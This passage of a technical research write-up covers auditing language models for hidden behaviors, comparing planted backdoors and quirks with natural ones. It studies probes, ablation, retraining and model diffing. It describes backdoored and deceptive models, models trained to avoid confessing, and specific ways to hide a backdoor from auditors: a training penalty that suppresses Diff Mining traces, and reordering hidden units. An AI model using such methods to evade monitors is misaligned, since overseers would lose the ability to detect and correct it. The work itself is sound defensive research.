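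The researcher should therefore measure transfer at several doses, starting within the natural range. A sudden jump in the effect is a warning sign. More general side effects also grow with dose, and in Raj's experiments the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the loss in language modeling was 0.82. Steering may not even move the behavior in the intended direction. In the free-text tests, steering against refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward refusal also lowered it, to 2.51.

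### When training changes a different part

An intervention on a shared stage can affect both behaviors even when training against one barely affects the other. Suppose the strength of behavior A is d_A × p and the strength of behavior B is d_B × p, where d_A and d_B are the strengths of their separate detectors and p is the strength of a shared output stage. Ablating the output stage removes both behaviors.

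Now suppose the researcher trains against A by gradient descent on (d_A × p)². If the steps are small, p² − d_A² stays constant. Starting from d_A = 0.5 and p = 2, training reduces d_A to 0 but p only to 1.94, so B weakens by just 3%. Starting from d_A = 2 and p = 0.5, training reduces p to 0 and B disappears. The shared mechanism is the same in both cases, but training mainly removes whichever factor started smaller.

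### Reading the patterns

The table lists common disagreements, along with experiments that could help explain them. The researcher should first check that each result exceeds its floor and that the ceiling leaves room for a higher score.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine without transfer | The shared component is idle, or backups replace it after ablation | Ablate the shared component while holding later components at their normal values. If both behaviors now weaken, backups were hiding its role. If neither does, it is probably idle. |
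| Low cosine with transfer | The signals meet in a later layer, the directions come from different layers or tokens, or the push was too strong | Compare the directions at the same layer and token, then follow the cosine into later layers. A rise suggests convergence. Repeat the intervention at lower doses and with later neurons kept in their normal ranges. |
| Shared parts without transfer | The parts are too large to separate the behaviors, the shared parts are idle, or backups take over | Count again with neurons or SAE features. Ablate the shared ones together, with and without holding later components fixed. |
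| One-way transfer | One behavior needs an extra step, one direction contains less of the shared part, or only one behavior has backups | Rebuild the less effective direction from a cleaner contrast. Then repeat the test while holding later components fixed. |
| Transfer at inference time, but not in training | Training changed a separate detector, or the intervention acted on a general output stage | Ablate A's original direction in the retrained model. If B still falls, but instructed agreement does not, a more specific shared part probably survived the training. |

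### The running example

In the running example, A and B have a corrected cosine of 0.51. The transfer score is 0.80 from A to B and 0.15 from B to A. The cosine uses a weakened copy of A, while the transfer scores use A at full strength. The researcher should measure everything on the same model, but the corrected cosine at full strength, 0.46, leads to the same reading here.

The scores most closely match one-way transfer, because only the score from A to B is clearly above its floor. This isn't enough to conclude that A's mechanism contains B's, because a simpler arrangement could produce almost the same scores.

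Suppose a single shared component, s, drives both behaviors. It accounts for 80% of the squared length of A's direction but only 20% of B's, and the remaining parts are inactive and at right angles to each other. The measured cosine is √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40. Ablating A's direction on B's prompts removes 80% of s, while ablating B's direction on A's prompts removes 20%. If each behavior weakens in proportion to s, the expected transfer scores are 0.80 and 0.20. The scores would differ because A's direction captures more of s than B's does, even though both behaviors depend on s in the same way.

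B's direction could contain so little of s because it mainly represents the user's expertise. To test this, the researcher can use only prompts that state expertise and build a new direction by subtracting the activations where the model disagrees from those where it agrees. This should remove most of the part that represents expertise. If the new direction lowers A much more than the old one did, the original score of 0.15 was low because the old direction mainly represented expertise.

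If the score stays low, the researcher can ablate B's direction again while holding later components at their normal values. A larger drop in A would mean that backup components had compensated for the first ablation. Otherwise, B may depend on a step that A doesn't use, such as trusting the user's knowledge. To test this, she can build a direction for expertise from prompts on which the model disagrees anyway, then ablate that direction on B's prompts. If B weakens, expertise still affects the answer after that layer.

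She should also check that the score of 0.80 isn't due to a general output stage. The earlier scores at layer 20 suggest that it isn't, because they were much higher for B than for instructed agreement. The training test gave a lower score from A to B, 0.46, possibly because training against A partly worked by weakening the detector for "Velmora", which B doesn't use. If ablating A's original direction in the retrained model still lowers B, part of the shared component survived the training.

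## Which kind of similarity an audit needs

In the running example, the planted behavior A and the natural behavior B have a cosine of 0.40, transfer scores of 0.80 and 0.15, and a training score of 0.46 from A to B. To predict whether a tool that works on A will also work on B, an auditor needs the measurement that matches what the tool does to the model, and she doesn't need to reconcile it with the others.

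### From the tool to the measure

Suppose the tool is a probe that measures activations along A's direction at layer 20 and raises an alarm when they exceed a threshold. It will catch B only if a statement of expertise pushes activations past that threshold along the same direction at the same layer. This is true whether or not the direction causes B.

The cosine is only one part of this condition. Let σ be the spread of ordinary prompts along A's direction, and assume that the readings are normally distributed and that B's prompts have the same spread. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts, the probe catches a share

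Φ(cos(v_A, v_B) × ‖v_B‖ / σ − 2.33)

of B's prompts, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose v_A and v_B both have length 2. With a spread of 0.5, the probe catches 95% of A's prompts but only 23% of B's. With a spread of 0.2, it catches 95% of B's prompts. The cosine is 0.40 in both cases.

Setting the threshold from A's prompts can also make the probe miss B. With a spread of 0.2, a threshold halfway between A's off and on prompts would be 1.0, and only 16% of B's prompts would exceed it. The auditor should therefore set the threshold from ordinary prompts.

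If the tool removes behaviors by ablating A's direction, the relevant number is the transfer score of 0.80 from A to B. The low score from B to A doesn't matter, because nobody plans to remove A by ablating B's direction. If a developer instead retrains the model against A and hopes that B will disappear too, the training score of 0.46 is more relevant. She should measure it with and without cues from the training data, since retraining can leave a behavior that appears only after a cue.

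Model diffing compares a model with its base model to find what training changed. An auditor can find B this way only if B's training left a trace like the ones she tested the tool on, which depends on how each behavior entered the model. The same kind of narrow fine-tuning can leave similar traces for two behaviors with separate mechanisms. Traces can also differ when the mechanism is shared, for example if one behavior came from a thousand concentrated examples and the other from hints scattered throughout training.

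| Tool | What B must have in common with A | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A similar reading at the monitored layer and token | Share of B's prompts caught at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| Ablation | Dependence on the direction that the tool removes | Transfer score from A to B |
| Retraining | Parts that the retraining changes | B's drop compared with a benign fine-tune |
| Model diffing | A similar trace of training | How clearly each behavior shows in the comparison, beside a control without the behavior |
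| Prompting | Prompts that bring out both behaviors | Share of searches that find each behavior |

### Is causal transfer always the right standard?

For ablation, an auditor should trust only causal transfer, because a similarity that has no effect on behavior may be a coincidence. That standard is too strict for detection: the SAE features in the Gaperon models that activated on a trigger without controlling the output could still have been used to detect it.

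A better argument for the causal standard is that causal signals are more likely to last. If a model needs a signal to produce a behavior, further training can't easily remove the signal and keep the behavior, though it could remove a by-product of the behavior at any time.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) produced such a disappearance on purpose. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention whales whenever a prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7». They then used Diff Mining, which compares the next-word scores of the fine-tuned model and its base on ordinary text. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first among 72,558 words and word pieces, even though the model didn't mention whales without the trigger.

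In a second version, trained with a penalty for giving whale words noticeable probability on ordinary prompts, the highest-ranked whale word fell to around 8,600th place. In another model, where the trigger was the topic of classical music, the same penalty pushed whale words out of the top 200. That model still brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% without the penalty. The behavior therefore did not require the trace that Diff Mining detected.

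This penalty was an attack by someone who knew which words the auditor would look for. Natural behaviors have no such attacker, but ordinary training could accidentally have a similar effect, for instance if human raters mark down off-topic remarks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the weights of the two models. The penalty didn't affect this method, but reordering and rescaling the network's hidden units did. In the best version of the method, the top whale word dropped from 1st to 101st, although the model's outputs all stayed the same. The reordering didn't affect the comparisons of outputs and activations, but none of the methods withstood both attacks.

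For a detector, the auditor needs to know whether B shows on the readout now and whether it will keep doing so. Causal transfer is evidence that it will, but the auditor still needs to measure whether B shows now, because a direction that drives B might vary so much on ordinary prompts that the probe rarely catches B. If the detector relies on a correlate without a known causal role, the auditor should test it again after each round of training.

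### How much the planting method matters

The similarity between A and B also depends on how someone planted A. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They fine-tuned finished models on example conversations, on documents describing the quirk, or on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). They tried each method with and without unrelated data. In a seventh version, they built the quirk into one stage of the model's original training, which comes closest to how a natural behavior arises.

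One tool they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, its answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The researchers then trained fresh models, called students, on conversations generated by the planted models. Although they matched each student to its teacher in how often it showed the quirk, the oracle's accuracy on the students fell to 16.3%. For students of DPO-trained models, it was only 5.6%. Accuracy was also low, at 10.8%, when the quirk was built into the original training.

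Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual planted models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers, not from that data. If they are right, a tool may score well on the usual planted models by detecting the style of the planting data, which a natural behavior wouldn't have.

Diluting the data with unrelated text doesn't reliably solve the problem. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and changed it little in four. The order of the training data mattered much less than the method, although the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

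*AuditBench* found similar differences in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. It planted each of 14 behaviors through either example conversations or documents describing the behavior. It then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or a stricter method that also penalizes confessions. The combinations gave 56 models. An automated investigator talked to each one, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

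Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stricter training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so the difference came from the training. Some of the difference may reflect how strongly the models showed the behaviors, which the researchers didn't match between the groups.

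The training also determined whether tools that use the model's activations helped the investigator. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but on models with the stricter training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with conversation alone. An auditor who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have expected them to help on the others too.

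### What makes a planted model realistic?

Wang and colleagues propose three requirements for a model organism. It should show the behavior under the right condition, keep the base model's general abilities, and produce natural outputs and activations. They turn these requirements into five measures:

- How often the behavior appears, with and without its condition.
- Accuracy on tests of general or specialist knowledge.
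- The quality of ordinary chat answers.
- How easily a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the base model's.
- How often words decoded from the average change in activations on ordinary text reveal the planted behavior.

Many existing model organisms do poorly on some of these. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models from the Pando suite, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The models kept 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss.

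They also used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words, to examine 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had made. The quirk was easier to read in organisms that had stayed closer to their base model. Readability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that more realistic training makes quirks harder to read, because the two studies use different ideas of realism. Szablewski and colleagues changed how the quirk entered the model, while Wang and colleagues measured how much the training had damaged the model. Damage could make a quirk harder to read by scrambling the activations, so a model organism that defeats the auditor's tools isn't necessarily realistic.

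The link between quality and readability also varies between behaviors. Wang and colleagues trained medical models with biases about patients' race, gender or age. The race bias was easier to read from the activations of models with higher medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49), while the gender bias was harder to read in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These results are only correlational. The five measures can help an auditor reject damaged organisms, but a good score doesn't mean the audit's results will apply to natural behaviors.

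### The same behavior with two triggers

The two whale models of Petrowitsch and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because they share a behavior but differ in the kind of trigger. In both, about a fifth of the training examples contained the behavior. The table gives the best rank of a relevant word in each method's list. For the weight and activation comparisons, it uses the strongest variant of each.

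| Method | String trigger («DEPLOY-7») | Topic trigger (classical music) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs, rank of a whale word | 1 | 1 |
| Comparing weights, rank of a whale word | 1 | 4 |
| Comparing activations, rank of a whale word | 2 | 40 |
| Searching the weights for the trigger, rank of a trigger word | 112 | 2 |

The output and weight comparisons found the behavior in both models. The activation comparison seems to favor the string trigger, but decoding the same activations with the simpler logit lens reversed the order (ranks of 131 and 61). The results of the trigger search depended heavily on the kind of trigger. In the model with the string trigger, the search ranked "whale" itself first, probably because the behavior's words dominated what the weights had learned to respond to. In the other model, it ranked "bach" second.

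The second-place ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because any of several musical words counted as a success, and a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers also ranked such words highly. The method had found the topic of the training prompts, which didn't have to be a trigger.

A different backdoor shows even more clearly that similar traces don't require a shared mechanism. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", and trained a control to refuse the same requests. When they trained only small adapters, refusal words ranked as high in the control, which had no backdoor, as in the backdoored model. Both models had learned something about refusal.

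Natural behaviors will probably be harder to find by model diffing. Each backdoor's examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers didn't test smaller shares. B's examples might be a tiny fraction of a model's training data, in which case the largest changes would mostly reflect everything else the model learned. The study also used one small model family and trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks are weak evidence.

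### From sleeper agents to unplanned behavior

The best-known detector of planted behavior is the probe in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the 2024 post discussed at the start. The probe also worked on other base models, triggers and training methods, and on models trained to insult the user. The researchers had planted the behavior in all of these models.

Both the researchers and critics suspect that planting the behavior helped create the signal. Training on two clearly separate groups of prompts, with opposite answers for each, rewards the model for separating the groups along one strong direction. A behavior that emerges from scattered, inconsistent examples may not need such a direction. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the probe may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple.

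*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) develops this objection and proposes measuring how a model's activations bend and move from layer to layer. Manson tested the idea on simulated conversations in which an assistant has reasons to hide something, and found that the measurements varied with how openly the model answered. But Manson didn't run probes on these conversations, so the claim that probes would fail on them is untested. The conversations also included scripted private thoughts for the assistant, which differs from deception that a model learned in training.

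*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises a separate problem. Many deception probes look for a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says, so they may miss a harmful model that has no such conflict. In the running example, "Velmora" might make the model agree with claims it still represents as false, while a cardiologist's statement might change what it represents as true. A deception probe would then catch A and miss B, even though both produce the same words.

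The most direct test would fit a detector on planted behaviors and score it on unplanned ones. Two studies come close to this. According to a LessWrong forum post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, simple probes of the kind that caught sleeper agents did not generalize to unintended deception that came from RLHF, a standard method of training on human feedback. This result applies to these probes, and a detector that uses a different signal might do better.

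The other study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tests one method on both kinds of behavior without fitting it on planted examples. The researchers trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then looked for new prompts on which the two models differed, because the copy could not learn a behavior that never appeared in its training.

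They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the relevant groups came first. For the planted Harry Potter trigger, ranking by distance scored 0.48 and ranking by angle scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for random rankings. For politically sensitive topics in Qwen2.5, ranking by distance did better, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.30 for angle and 0.16 for random rankings.

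The method therefore found a behavior that the researchers hadn't planted, although Qwen's developers may have trained it in deliberately. The reversal also shows a risk in tuning on planted behaviors, since an auditor who had used the Harry Potter model to choose between the two scores would have picked the worse one for Qwen.

This method would probably miss B. Users often mention their professions in ordinary chats, so the copied model could also learn to defer to experts, and the difference between the models would disappear. The method depends on both behaviors being absent from the ordinary prompts, but their internal mechanisms don't need to be similar.

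### Natural behaviors that nobody has found

Comparisons between planted and natural behaviors can only include natural behaviors that someone has already found, and these may be the ones that are easy to find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers often don't know the ground truth about natural misalignment.

Suppose a model has 100 natural behaviors, half of them easy to find and half hard. Researchers have discovered 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, 45 in total. A new tool finds 90% of the easy behaviors and 10% of the hard ones. It would therefore find 81% of the 45 known behaviors but only 25% of the 55 unknown ones.

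Some evidence suggests that such a bias could arise in practice. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, an auditor with only chat access was better at recovering a bias the more often the model mentioned it in its reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Researchers have probably also been more likely to notice natural behaviors that models state openly.

The auditor can reduce the bias by testing on behaviors found by methods unrelated to her tool. If the tool is a probe, these behaviors might come from user complaints or from a search of the training data for misleading patterns. This doesn't remove the bias completely, because some behaviors may be hard to find by any method.

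### What 20 successes on 20 models show

Suppose a tool finds the hidden behavior in all 20 planted models on which the auditor tests it. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 14%. With one failure in 20, the limit would be about 22%. She would need 59 successes in a row to bring the limit below 5%.

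The calculation assumes the 20 models are random draws from the group she wants to describe. If she made all of them by fine-tuning on example conversations, the limit applies only to models made that way, and not to natural behaviors, because the sample contains none.

It may not even apply to other planted models. Suppose she made five models with each of four training methods, and the method completely determines whether the tool works. She then has four independent successes instead of 20, and the upper limit on the share of methods for which the tool fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. If she used only one method, the limit is 95%. Real training methods don't determine success so completely, but the results from *AuditBench* suggest that 20 models made one way provide much less evidence than 20 made in different ways.

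The auditor also needs clean models as controls, because a tool that reports a backdoor every time would succeed on all 20 planted models. The best controls are models trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

### An order of work with access to the weights

An auditor who can read and change the model's weights might proceed as follows:

1. Write down what the tool reads or changes, including the layer, token position and threshold, and choose the measure that matches it.
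2. Test the tool on behaviors planted in several ways. These should include student models and, if possible, behaviors built into the original training. Match how often the behaviors appear, and check the models for damage.
3. Run the tool on controls that saw the same prompts but learned normal answers.
4. Collect natural behaviors that people found by other means, and confirm that each depends on its condition.
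5. Freeze the tool's settings and run it on these natural behaviors.
6. Take the matching similarity measure between planted and natural behaviors, with its floor and ceiling.
7. Repeat the test after further training, and add a tool that relies on a different kind of evidence.

The fifth step is more informative about B than any similarity score, because if B is already known, the auditor can check directly whether the tool finds it. Similarity measures help explain the result and judge how far it might extend. For example, if the probe catches B through a signal that also appears in several other natural behaviors, the auditor has some reason to expect that signal in undiscovered ones, but little reason if the probe catches B only because both sets of prompts contain short medical claims.

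### What remains possible with less access

An auditor who doesn't have the weights but can read activations can still use probes. If she has access to a fine-tuning service, she can train the model against A and measure B, provided she also runs a benign fine-tune for comparison. If she can see the word probabilities of both the model and its base model, she can compare their outputs on ordinary text.

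Prompting alone can also be effective. In *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation, and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with the three best tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. These tools did better overall than any tool that used activations. But they require more control than a normal chat service gives, because the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer, make the model generate the user's messages, or remove the chat format.

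Prompting with one of these tools may have worked partly because the behavior was planted. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool made them generate users' messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. The investigator then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training against confession. The models had probably learned to write such users from the data used to plant the behavior. The tool might not reveal the condition for a natural behavior that emerged from a few scattered examples.

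### Wording a claim

A claim about a tool should name the models it was tested on, the way their behaviors arose, the rate of false alarms and the measure used. "The probe detects hidden behaviors" leaves all of this out, and "A and B share a mechanism" doesn't imply that the probe will catch B. For the running example, with a spread of 0.5 and 20 successful tests on planted models, the auditor could write:

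At layer 20, the probe caught 23% of the prompts in which users state their expertise, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts. It also found all 20 behaviors we planted by fine-tuning on example conversations, so we estimate with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 14% of behaviors planted this way. We have no estimate of how often it misses natural behaviors that nobody has found.
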